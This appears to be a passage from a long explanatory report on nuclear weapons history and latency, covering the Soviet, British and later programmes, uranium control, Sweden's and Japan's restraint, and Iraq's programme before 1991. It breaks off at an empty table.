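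Espionage data from Fuchs, together with the Smyth Report, gave Soviet planners the confidence to put plutonium first and let enrichment follow more slowly, whereas the Americans had needed to pursue both urgently. Khariton and Kurchatov, under pressure to be quick, could also choose a design they knew had worked. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without spies, but later.

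### The attempt to buy up the world's uranium

The United States deliberately helped cause the Soviet shortage of uranium ore. In June 1944 the United States and Britain created the Combined Development Trust, with General Groves as chairman, to secure uranium for themselves and keep it from others, above all the Soviet Union. The trust also bought thorium, which reactors can turn into another fissile material.

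Groves's staff first went through tens of thousands of documents to find out where the ore was, gathering information on more than 50 countries, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). The Trust then bought what it could. Belgium granted exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo, and Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep their supplies from the Soviet Union. Between 1944 and 1947, Groves paid $37.5 million into a special account outside the usual auditing, according to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*. American forces also removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany they were about to hand over to the Soviet army, and bombed the plant near Berlin that had made uranium metal for the German project.

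In December 1945, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (Groves, 1945) gave the US secretary of war an estimate of how much the Trust's countries controlled.

| Source of uranium | Trust countries | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | 3% |
| Large lower-grade deposits that could soon be commercial | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
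| Large low-grade deposits, ten years or more ahead, if cost did not matter | 35% (United States and India) | 65% (Russia and Argentina) |

The 97% covers only the mines working in 1945, so it overstates the Trust's control of the world's uranium. Uranium had had few uses before the war, and few people had looked for it. The Trust has less than half of the uranium in the last row, which counts ore regardless of cost. Groves thought that the Soviet Union could probably not exploit its own poor ores "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". Stalin did disregard them, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense.

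The letter also does not mention Germany, which held the ore that mattered most at first. It assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium, and Khariton had already found about that much in Neustadt. The scheme was not secret from the Soviet Union, its main target, because Donald Maclean, a diplomat at the British embassy in Washington, was a Soviet agent. Groves did tell the secretary of war plainly that complete control of the world's supply was impossible.

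In 1948 Groves wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union lacked the "precision industry, technical skill or scientific numerical strength" to come close to repeating the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the next year, which seemed alarmingly early to Washington but was two years later than Kurchatov had first scheduled. Groves had judged Soviet industry by its general level, but a dictatorship could divert resources from the rest of the economy to one project. He also underestimated the physicists and the German specialists who went to the Soviet Union. One of those specialists, Nikolaus Riehl, helped set up uranium metal production and became a Hero of Socialist Labour after the test.

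Western intelligence had begun tracing Soviet uranium supplies. Lowenhaupt's CIA history, *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, reports that by 1946 the British knew a ten-ton wagon of ore was leaving the Jáchymov area every ten days for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow. A shipping document later showed that a factory there was making large amounts of uranium metal, and analysts concluded that the Soviet Union was at least trying to build a large plutonium reactor. They still did not know how much plutonium it had, and the 1949 test surprised them.

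The Trust's effort to control ore was the first serious attempt to stop the bomb by controlling material instead of knowledge, and it failed. It may have delayed the Soviet program. If 100 tons of oxide saved Kurchatov a year, then ore was scarce enough in 1945 and 1946 for a shortage to slow him down. But ore is the hardest form of the material to control because it is the most widespread and least processed. The Soviet Union also occupied half of Central Europe, where the Trust had no inspectors and no agreement under which to send any. The later safeguards system has both, and it concentrates on enriched uranium and plutonium instead of ore.

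### Britain's slower copy

Britain had advantages that should have made its task easier. In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, showed that a bomb was feasible, and their work led to the report that went to Moscow. More than twenty British scientists later worked at Los Alamos, several in central roles. Britain was also a partner in the Trust and had a share in its uranium.

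The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended its collaboration with Britain. Britain began its own bomb project in 1947 and, like the Soviet Union, decided to copy the bomb used on Nagasaki. British scientists had left their written records at Los Alamos, as the two governments had agreed, so they compiled a working manual from memory, hoping to duplicate the weapon "without all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs, whose spying had also helped the Soviet project, was especially useful because the spying had kept his memory fresh and he had taken documents with him.

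The manual listed the components and explained the principle clearly, but it was much weaker on manufacturing. No member of the mission had seen every part of the laboratory's work, and Britain's official history calls the members' knowledge of how to cast and handle plutonium "sketchy". They had to repeat experiments whose numerical results were in American files. They also had to devise manufacturing techniques, which the production workers then practised until they could do them reliably.

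In November 1944, British planners envisaged an atomic research establishment for both reactors and weapons with fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952, the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon alone. William Penney, who led the weapon project, altered the American design in September 1950 because he feared an accident when the crew assembled the bomb in flight, as the British air plan required. His team changed it again in 1951. In the rushed final year, the supply of plutonium was one of many worries, along with assembly, castings and electrical systems.

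A larger share of Britain's visible trouble than of the Soviet Union's lay in weapon engineering. But Britain was also short of money and people, partly because other parts of the government resisted releasing skilled staff, and it could devote fewer resources to fissile material. Stalin's scientists did not face the same shortages of money and staff. They had no American colleagues to ask and, at first, almost no uranium, but they finished four years after receiving the design. The British finished five years after starting their project.

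### The argument that weapons could be "uninvented"

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that only the written knowledge of how to make the bomb cannot be uninvented. The difficulties of the Soviet and British programmes are central to their case. They were responding to opponents of disarmament, who often said during the Cold War that disarmament was futile because nobody could uninvent the bomb.

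"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" argues that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge, which disappears if the people who have it stop practising and train no successors. If the nuclear powers disarmed and designed nothing for, say, two generations, the textbooks and drawings would survive but the skills might not. If those skills were lost, anyone who wanted a bomb would have to repeat something like the original invention, and in that limited sense the weapons would have been uninvented.

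MacKenzie and Spinardi base part of their case for the first claim on the history of Los Alamos. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to bother joining, because the job would be easy once there was plutonium. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some were purifying plutonium, which the planners had not expected to do there, but most of the unexpected problems were in practical engineering.

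The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers said their computer programs were approximations and that they considered a prediction within 25% of the measured yield pretty good. Knowing when to trust the programs took judgement. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, and by one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One man had tried to write all of this knowledge down in a classified textbook but had given up.

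Some evidence suggests that such judgement can decay. The United States voluntarily stopped testing for about three years from 1958. Older designers remembered that their colleagues came to trust the computer programs more during the pause, particularly after some senior staff left. When testing resumed, one explosion showed that the designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons.

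The designers had a motive to exaggerate the importance of their own judgement, because many of them opposed a permanent ban on testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and that the laboratories' computer specialists did not claim their programs could replace it. Both points support the designers' account, but nearly all the interviewees had spent their careers on advanced weapons, which leave less margin for error than a crude first bomb.

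The record of other countries therefore matters more. If tacit knowledge is important, the work should have been about as hard for later programmes as for the first, and copies should have differed slightly from the original.

| Country | Start | First test | Began by copying a design? | Close contact with earlier designers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1942, top priority from 1945 | 1949 | Yes | No |
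| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No | No |

The French weapon project employed more than 750 people in 1957, not counting those making plutonium, and three times as many in 1959. China's Soviet advisers taught thousands of nuclear engineers but said so little about weapons that their hosts remembered them as "mute monks". When the advisers left in 1960, they shredded their papers, though the Chinese could still read some useful data on the scraps. In both countries the obstacles seem to have been mainly practical. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and still needed several years to master it.

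These cases fit the prediction, but the time needed to produce fissile material could also explain them. Every country in the table had to build an industry to make it, which took years however good its designers were. France had neither a design to copy nor former Los Alamos designers, yet it took about as long as Britain, which had both. Documents and personal contact may be poor substitutes for doing the work, or weapon design may seldom have been what delayed the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody can know how long the design work would have taken if the material had been available from the start.

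The Livermore laboratory is the one case that avoids this problem, because it could use the American stock of material. Founded in 1952, it had access to Los Alamos's written knowledge, but its first two tests, in 1953, failed, one of them leaving the test tower standing. However, Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so this was hardly a test of copying. Other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts against a strong version of their view.

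Of the four countries that developed hydrogen bombs after the United States, three moved from fission to hydrogen bombs faster than the Americans had. The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed also thought that written knowledge was more useful for hydrogen bombs than for fission bombs. This fits Bethe's view that the hydrogen bomb, unlike the fission bomb, involved a real secret.

### What later builders have that the first ones lacked

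Even if every designer retired, people would still know that the bomb works. The French had thought only a superpower could build one until the British test of 1952 helped change their minds. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that no future builder will face that doubt, and that this alone makes reinvention more likely. They also accept that some of the skills survive in civilian nuclear power and in industries that use explosives.

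Machines can also now do some work that once required learned skills. By the mid-1990s anyone could buy computers as fast as those that American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's 2013 article in the CIA's journal, gives an example from biology. Copying DNA in the laboratory once depended on a technician with "golden hands", but later a purchased machine could do it. MacKenzie and Spinardi counter that Iraq bought a great deal of equipment before 1991 and still lacked both enough skilled people and a settled design. That is a fair reply for the early 1990s, but as machines take over more of these skills, fewer can be lost during a long pause.

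The Livermore experiment is a harder objection to answer. Three physicists recreated a basic design from published sources, although they built nothing. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the national programmes may have worked harder on design than they needed to. Most governments wanted the first bomb to lead to a sophisticated arsenal, and none had reason to economise on design when the material cost so much more. Nobody is known to have tried to build a crude bomb from stolen or purchased material, so the historical record does not rule out a shorter route.

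Dennis makes the more modest claim that a country without tacit knowledge will fail more often at first, spend more and take longer, but will not have to give up. He calls the lack of such knowledge a "show slower" instead of a show stopper, and thinks it is valuable because it gives other governments time to act. His claim fits the Soviet and British cases well, but he takes much of his evidence about them from MacKenzie and Spinardi, so his agreement with them is not an independent check.

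MacKenzie and Spinardi also hoped to gain time. They compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction. They imagined that after a long enough gap, a state trying to rebuild its weapons would be slow enough for others to catch it, especially if it also had to make new fissile material. They still regarded control of that material as the key part of the nonproliferation system.

Later work on disarmament has widened the argument from skills to everything that sustains a weapons programme. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the plants, the institutions and the beliefs that make the weapons seem worth having. He thinks a state determined to rebuild regardless of time and cost could probably do so even with all of these gone, but that rebuilding would be harder if it had also given up its reactors and fuel plants.

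## Sweden and Japan, which could build weapons and did not

Sweden and Japan have had strong science, advanced industry and nuclear power for decades, and neither has built a nuclear weapon. They are therefore better cases than the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China for studying whether countries without a bomb lacked the means or chose not to build one. Those four governments all wanted a bomb, so their programmes can't answer that question.

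### Sweden keeps the option open

A couple of weeks after Hiroshima, Sweden's military leaders asked the new National Defence Research Institute (FOA) how the country might use the new technology. FOA's first report, in 1948, was encouraging. Sweden had able scientists and large deposits of low-grade uranium ore, and the main drawback was the cost. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes how the government tied the military work to civilian nuclear power. In 1947 the government had set up a company, AB Atomenergi, to develop reactors. Under a 1949 agreement, FOA took on the weapons research, while Atomenergi was to build reactors and a reprocessing plant that could serve civilian or military purposes.

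Sweden wanted to be independent of foreign suppliers, and the United States attached strict conditions to its nuclear exports. Sweden therefore chose reactors that run on natural uranium and use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, to slow the neutrons. It could then mine its own fuel and do without enrichment. It hoped to get the heavy water from Norway and later from a Swedish plant, which it never built.

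The public heard little about this until 1954, when the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly supported nuclear weapons. The Conservatives soon took his side. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and their women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, became the strongest opponent. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, had studied physics and at first favoured the weapon, but he put off the decision because he did not want it to break up his party. In July 1958 parliament approved only "protection research", meaning research on how to survive other countries' nuclear weapons, and postponed the decision on Swedish ones, a policy politicians called "freedom of action".

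In practice FOA went on studying weapon design and costs. Olof Forssberg ran an official inquiry in 1987 and concluded that FOA had stayed within the government's rules. Jonter (2001), in *Sweden and the Bomb*, disagreed after reading the declassified files. He found that FOA had overstepped the rules a few times, for instance by commissioning a detailed study of plutonium production in 1960, and he thinks ministers knew. The Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate (SKI) paid for his work and sent it to the IAEA with Sweden's declaration under the Additional Protocol, to show that the weapons research was over. SKI planned to do the same with a second SKI review, *Nuclear weapons research in Sweden*, which covers cooperation between civilian and military researchers.

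By 1962 a Swedish military study group had proposed 100 tactical weapons and estimated that they would cost between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor, depending on the reactor and delivery system. That was about 5% of the defence budget for 1965 to 1975. The group thought the armed forces could absorb this without serious cuts to other weapons.

### How close Sweden came

Jonter's research contains several estimates of how far Sweden was from a weapon, and they differ widely.

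| Date of estimate | Source of estimate | Time to a first Swedish weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | FOA | Within six years, if the work speeded up |
| 1959 | Planning study | Ready in 1966 |
| 1962 | Military study group | Ready in 1972, or sooner with prompt orders of heavy water |
| 1965 | Military staff | 5.5 years from a decision to production |
| 1985–86 | Christer Larsson, a journalist | Six months from a decision in 1965 |
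| 2001 | Jonter | Probably within two years, as of the mid-1960s |

Swedish planners estimated that the country was about six years from a bomb in 1955 and five and a half years from one in 1965. The two estimates are only roughly comparable because they assumed different programmes, but Swedish scientists had learned a great deal in between. In 1961 a working party under the supreme commander thought the scientists knew enough to make a crude device if someone supplied the fissile material.

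Sweden had no reprocessing plant, and the working party expected one to take four years to build. FOA used about 0.7 kg of plutonium in all its research, less than a tenth of the IAEA's significant quantity, and it borrowed the plutonium for its 1960s experiments from another European country. Jonter therefore rejects Larsson's estimate of six months. His own estimate of two years is also hard to reconcile with four years of construction, and the staff's estimate of five and a half years looks safer. Jonter (2010) uses the looser phrase "within a few years" in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*.

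### Why Sweden stopped

Sweden had uranium and good engineers, but as the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Sverige, USA och kärnenergin* points out, it had to work with other countries to develop nuclear energy. This gave the United States leverage over the programme. At the end of the 1950s, the United States cut the price of enriched uranium, which buyers had to promise not to use for weapons. This made light-water reactors, which use ordinary water and enriched fuel, cheaper for Swedish utilities to run than heavy-water reactors. Planners had meant to use a heavy-water reactor at Marviken for the weapons programme, but they had to look for an alternative when it became likely that Marviken would start on American fuel, which came with American inspection.

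The Swedes suspected a political motive for the low price, and in January 1963 the Swedish researcher Jan Rydberg asked Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, whether there was one. Seaborg denied it, then asked whether Sweden was planning to build nuclear weapons. Jonter left the American motive open in 2001, but by 2019 he wrote that the United States had lowered the price to limit proliferation. The low price separated Sweden's civilian programme from its military one. By 1965 a Swedish bomb would have needed its own reactor, and the military could no longer count on the power programme to pay for most of the equipment.

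American defence policy also gave Sweden reasons not to build a bomb. In 1960 the US National Security Council resolved to oppose a Swedish bomb, and recorded that the United States would be prepared to help if the Soviet bloc attacked only Sweden. There is no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government, but Swedish commanders seem to have sensed the change and concluded that the American nuclear umbrella covered Sweden. Sweden was also buying American missile technology, which it could lose by building a bomb.

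Meanwhile the armed forces lost interest. The army and navy feared that the air force would take most of the nuclear money, and the air force feared for its new fighter aircraft. In 1965 the supreme commander called the matter political and asked only for research funds. Public opinion had also turned against the weapon, from 40% in favour and 36% against in 1957 polls to 17% in favour and 69% against by 1965. Erlander had changed his mind by 1961, when he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable.

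In 1966 the Swedish government refused to fund the preparations that FOA wanted. Jonter treats this refusal as the real end of the plans. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 19 August 1968 and ratified it in January 1970.

Jonter gives no single cause, though he doubts that Sweden would have reversed course without Erlander. The causes overlap too much in time for anyone to rank them with confidence. Sweden could have afforded a reprocessing plant and had bought land for one, so its lack of plutonium did not force the outcome. It had no plutonium because governments kept postponing the decision, and as they did, the cost of a weapon rose and support for one fell.

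### Japan's plutonium

A shortage of material cannot explain Japan's restraint. Japan has enrichment and reprocessing plants, and it owns a large stock of separated plutonium. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) puts the stock at about 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025. About 9.9 tonnes were in Japan. The rest was in Britain (21.7 tonnes) and France (12.8 tonnes), where plants had reprocessed Japanese fuel under contract. The plutonium in Japan amounts to more than 1,200 significant quantities. Spent fuel in the country contains about 201 tonnes of unseparated plutonium.

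Japan's plutonium came from power reactor fuel, and the country plans to use it as fuel again, mixed with uranium. Much of the domestic stock is already mixed powder or finished fuel assemblies, including 1.3 tonnes that arrived from France in 2025 as fuel for the Takahama power station. Its source and form make the plutonium less convenient for a bomb than plutonium from a military reactor, but the IAEA still classes it as "direct use" material.

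Japan publishes unusually detailed accounts of its nuclear material, including discrepancies. In 2025 the discrepancy at its reprocessing plants was 3.2 kg in a stock of nearly 3,800 kg, and at its fuel fabrication plant it was 0.5 kg in the other direction. The IAEA found no sign of diverted material or undeclared activity, and concluded in June 2026 that all nuclear material in Japan had remained in peaceful use.

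The size of the stock is harder to defend. Japan's policy is to hold no plutonium without a specific purpose, and in 2018 its Atomic Energy Commission promised to reduce the total. The total has barely changed since 2023, when it was 44.5 tonnes according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Status of plutonium management in Japan in 2024* (2025). Japan separated no plutonium in 2024 or 2025, but its reactors used none of the stock. Germany, Belgium and Switzerland, the other states without nuclear weapons that report under the same international guidelines, each hold almost no plutonium on their territory.

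Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a weapon range from almost no time to several years. Joe Biden, then US vice-president, said in 2016 that Japan could do it "virtually overnight". In 2006 the newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* reported on an internal Japanese government study that estimated a prototype warhead would take three to five years.

Much of the gap between short and long estimates comes from what they include. A short estimate usually assumes that the state seizes material it already has and builds only one crude device. A longer one may include new plants, a warhead small enough for a missile, and perhaps a test. The Swedish figures differ partly for the same reason, since Larsson was thinking of a first device and the military staff of a programme to make 100. None of these estimates includes the time a government would need to win support at home. In Sweden, that debate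 lasted over a decade and ended with a decision not to build the weapons.

### Counting the countries that could

Nuclear latency, the ability to build weapons without having done so, is hard to measure. One often-repeated claim is that 35 to 40 countries could build weapons within several months. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, traces this claim to a Greenpeace statement that attributed it to Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA. ElBaradei did speak of "virtual nuclear weapon States", but in a remark about countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants.

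Scholars' counts of "latent" countries, meaning those able to build nuclear weapons, have ranged from 69, if any civilian nuclear programme is enough, down to five, if the state must have large fuel production plants and no weapons. Stephen Meyer's 1984 count of 34 used ten indicators, such as steel output, nitric acid production and the supply of physicists, but did not consider whether a country had a plant that could make fissile material. A later, similar index gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela top marks for 2001, although none of them could make fissile material. Jonter used Meyer's criteria when he argued that Sweden became latent in 1955, two years earlier than Meyer had thought, so his date reflects Sweden's expertise and industry, not its ability to make plutonium.

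In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) searched public sources for enrichment and reprocessing plants in the 69 countries that had ever built a research reactor, requiring at least two independent sources for each plant. They found 241 plants from 1939 to 2012, and version 1.2 of the dataset, *nl_1.2_df*, lists 253. Thirty-one countries had at least one working plant, and ten of those went on to acquire nuclear weapons.

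The count of 31 is based on a loose test, since a single laboratory is enough to qualify and about 40% of the plants were laboratories. The list includes Algeria and Yugoslavia as well as Japan. Fuhrmann and Tkach acknowledge that the test is loose and record the size of each plant so that others can apply a stricter one. Their dataset is still better evidence than the older indexes, because it measures the step that took most of the money and time in the early programmes.

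### A resting point, a bargaining chip or a step

Some analysts think a state can stay latent indefinitely. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that latency is not necessarily proliferation and points to a commercial motive for enrichment (RSIS, 2026). Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and an American law will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028, so countries are considering their own plants as insurance. In Fuhrmann and Tkach's data, about 40% of plants served only civilian purposes.

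Others see such plants as a step towards a weapon, and the same data partly support this view. Twenty-two of the 31 countries built at least one plant with a military purpose, and 21 built at least one in secret. The ten that acquired weapons are all among the 22, almost by definition, since a plant that makes material for bombs counts as military. The other 12 did not end up with an arsenal, so building a plant with a military purpose evidently does not commit a government to acquiring weapons.

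A third view is that latency is useful in itself. A latent state can threaten to build weapons if others attack it or press it too hard, and the threat may work even if the state would rather not carry it out. Fuhrmann and Tkach tested part of this idea on military disputes between 1945 and 2000. With other factors held constant, a latent state was nearly 40% less likely to become the target of a dispute. Latent states also seemed more likely to start disputes, but that result disappeared when Fuhrmann and Tkach controlled for active weapons programmes.

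They rightly call these findings preliminary, because the study shows a correlation without establishing the cause. A country that can build an enrichment plant may be a less tempting target for other reasons. Fuhrmann took the argument further in a 2024 book, *Influence Without Arms*, where he concludes that latency can deter attacks and bring diplomatic influence, but can also provoke conflict and arms races.

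*Atomic Ambiguity*, a study of how the United States treats latent nuclear states, adds that doubt about a state's intentions may give Washington a reason to cooperate with it. Sweden's access to American missiles and cheap fuel partly fits that account. But the United States lowered the price of uranium for other countries too, and there is little sign that Sweden used its ability to build weapons as a threat.

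The three views are less opposed than they sound. The same plant can supply fuel under one government and become the start of a weapons programme under the next. A foreign government cannot tell which from the plant alone, so it has to judge the intentions of whoever is in power.

### Japan's debate in 2026

Japan's commitment rests partly on law. Its Atomic Energy Basic Act limits nuclear energy to peaceful purposes, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it to make nuclear weapons. The commitment also rests on the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, which Prime Minister Eisaku Sato set out in 1967 and parliament endorsed in 1971. The principles state that Japan will not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country.

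Sanae Takaichi's government is reconsidering the last of Japan's three non-nuclear principles, which bars nuclear weapons from entering the country, as it revises its three main security documents. In October 2026 Takaichi told parliament that the government still upheld the principles but that there was "still room for discussion" of their wording in the documents, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) reported in November that the government was considering an exception for emergencies while keeping the principles. The idea goes back to 2010, when Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada said that a government might have to let an American ship carrying nuclear weapons into port if Japan's security depended on it.

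The matter was still open in early December. The government hoped to finish the documents by 18 December, and its expert panel was leaning towards keeping the principles while noting calls to debate the ban on entry, according to CCTV News' *日本拟年内修订“安保三文件”* (2026), a Chinese state television report. Some Japanese experts oppose even a limited change, including Atsuko Higashino of the University of Tsukuba, who argues in The Japan Times' *Deterrence can be enhanced without nonnuclear rule change, professor says* (2026) that Japan should leave the issue out of the revision.

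This debate is about American weapons on Japanese soil, and the reported proposals would keep the bans on possessing and producing nuclear weapons. In *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, a column for China's state news agency, Lu (2026) calls the exception for American weapons a first step towards a Japanese bomb and says that people close to Takaichi have openly suggested that Japan should have one. China has its own reasons to interpret Japanese policy in the worst way, and talk by people close to a prime minister does not amount to a weapons programme. But Japan is now discussing a subject that its governments long treated as closed, although its plants and plutonium stock have hardly changed.

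Wennstrom, in an opinion piece for *The Spectator*, argues that Sweden could leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and return to its old weapons plans, but admits that the main hurdle is its lack of enrichment or reprocessing plants. Sweden would have to build one first, which would take years and be hard to hide. Japan already has the plants and several tonnes of separated plutonium, so other countries would have much less time to dissuade its government if it decided to build a weapon.

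## Iraq before 1991

Unlike Sweden, which could have built a bomb but decided against it, Iraq decided to build one and spent more than a decade trying to acquire the means. It had oil money, physicists trained abroad and the backing of its leader, Saddam Hussein. Because it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, it had to hide the work or pass it off as research. When an American-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991, five months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the programme had made only a few grams of material that could go into a weapon.

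### The French reactor

Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* dates Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons to 1971, when Iraq feared that Israel had them. Iraq first asked France for a type of reactor that would have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused but agreed in 1975 to supply a research reactor, usually called Osirak. Saddam, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

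In April 1979, Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant, damaging the reactor's core before it was delivered to Iraq. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in under two minutes, shortly before it was due to start up.

Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made each year differ by a factor of eight. The last column below is calculated from the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg.

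| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Years to one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | About 1 kg | 8 |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 |
| French | About 4 kg | 2 |
| Israeli | About 8 kg | 1 |

The Iraqi figure comes from a declaration Iraq made to inspectors years later, when it had reason to make the reactor look harmless, but the CIA's figure is even lower.

All four estimates assume that nobody would have stopped Iraq. French technicians worked at the site every day, and IAEA inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks. France also supplied the fuel and could have cut it off. It had sent only about 12 kg of highly enriched uranium, less than half a significant quantity, and wanted to switch to a fuel with too little uranium-235 for a bomb. Daragahi (2021), in *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam’s nuclear*, reports on documents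 describing secret French plans to keep Iraq from getting a weapon.

Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, thought the inspections would fail. He pointed out that after an Iranian air raid in 1980, Iraq shut inspectors out for several months, saying the building was unsafe. Reiter replies that French technicians could still reach the fuel during those months and that the IAEA later accounted for all of it. His reply is good for as long as the French stayed, but their agreement with Iraq ran only until 1989.

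### An abandoned American method

Three months after the raid, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist. The regime had detained him after he tried to defend a colleague it had arrested and tortured, according to The New York Review of Books. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because leaving would reveal Iraq's intentions. He also took charge of a secret programme to enrich uranium.

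The fullest account of what followed is *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997) by Albright, who took part in the later inspections and interviewed Iraqi and German participants. In 1981 Iraqi scientists compared the known methods of enrichment and chose electromagnetic separation, in which a magnetic field bends the paths of light atoms more than heavy ones. The Manhattan Project had used it at Oak Ridge to make uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The United States gave up the method once gaseous diffusion worked, and declassified much of the technology.

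The Iraqis could therefore read how the machines worked, and they improved on the American magnets. They also liked that the equipment was large and stationary, which suited engineers with little experience. Centrifuges, which spin at very high speed, looked too difficult. Export-control lists of the time also omitted the main electromagnetic equipment. But the method required long development and a lot of labour and money.

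The work was slow even with the help of open literature. Iraq did not sign a contract for its first electromagnetic enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, until 1987. By August 1990 the plant was at least a year behind schedule. Albright estimates that it would have produced its first planned batch of weapons-grade uranium in 1993 or later, or in 1992 if it had started from low-enriched uranium, which Iraq tried and failed to buy abroad.

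Gaseous diffusion, Iraq's second choice, was less successful. In 1987 the group working on it, led by Mahdi Obeidi, left Jafar's organisation and switched to centrifuges. Some inspectors attributed the split to a clash of personalities and to the group's doubts about the electromagnetic method. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear official, said that Obeidi had boasted he could separate uranium in the laboratory, and that Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, had demanded that he prove it. Other Iraqi scientists accuse Hamza of exaggeration.

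Kamel supervised the new group, and his contacts in the arms trade led it to German centrifuge specialists. Albright considers their help from 1988 to 1990 the key to the group's steady progress. When Iraq invaded Kuwait, the group had one working centrifuge and could make others, but it was still a few years from running a centrifuge plant.

Albright puts the cost of the enrichment effort, which covered at least five methods, at more than $1 billion. After inflation, that is about a tenth of what the United States spent at Oak Ridge. Reiter says the whole programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Albright's figure is only a minimum, but $10 billion still looks too high. It would make enrichment a small part of the total, whereas in the American programme it was a large part.

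### The crash plan of 1990

Iraq formally decided in 1988 to build a nuclear weapon and hoped to have the first by the summer of 1991. When it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its own plants were still years from supplying the material for one. But it had highly enriched uranium in fuel for its Soviet reactor and a smaller French one, all of it under IAEA safeguards.

In mid-August the leadership ordered its scientists to recover the uranium from this fuel and build one bomb within six months. They were several months behind schedule when coalition bombing stopped the work. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* quotes a US intelligence estimate from the time that Iraq would need six months to a year to build a device if it had a supply of highly enriched uranium, and that the device would be too big for a missile.

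Inspectors found the fuel soon after the war. During the bombing, the Iraqis had moved the used fuel from the research centre and buried it in pits on farmland, and they readily showed the inspectors where it was.

### What Iraq had made, and how long it still needed

In a report to the Security Council, the IAEA (2003) found no sign that Iraq had itself produced more than "a few grams" of weapon-usable material. This included about five grams of plutonium, roughly 1/1,600 of a significant quantity. Iraq had been at or close to the threshold of success with electromagnetic separation and with its first centrifuges. It had made little progress with gaseous diffusion, chemical enrichment or laser enrichment.

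Iraq had enough uranium, which Stalin had struggled to get, but it was short of working plants to enrich it. In 1991 it revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, some imported and some from its own deposits. This was about 40 significant quantities, which the IAEA sets at 10 tonnes each for natural uranium.

Iraq's weapon design was also unfinished. The IAEA found that Iraq had made "major progress" but still faced "significant hurdles" before it could complete a first device. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a 1998 digest by the Federation of American Scientists, is more alarming and states that Iraq lacked only the fissile material. The IAEA's more cautious finding seems safer to rely on, but the agency admitted some uncertainty about the design work because Iraq never produced all the documents.

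Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo who has done archival research on the programme, argues in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, published by War on the Rocks, that Iraq would most likely have acquired nuclear weapons if it had not invaded Kuwait. Her date for a first weapon and the other estimates depend heavily on where Iraq was to get the fissile material.

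| Source of estimate | Source of material | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
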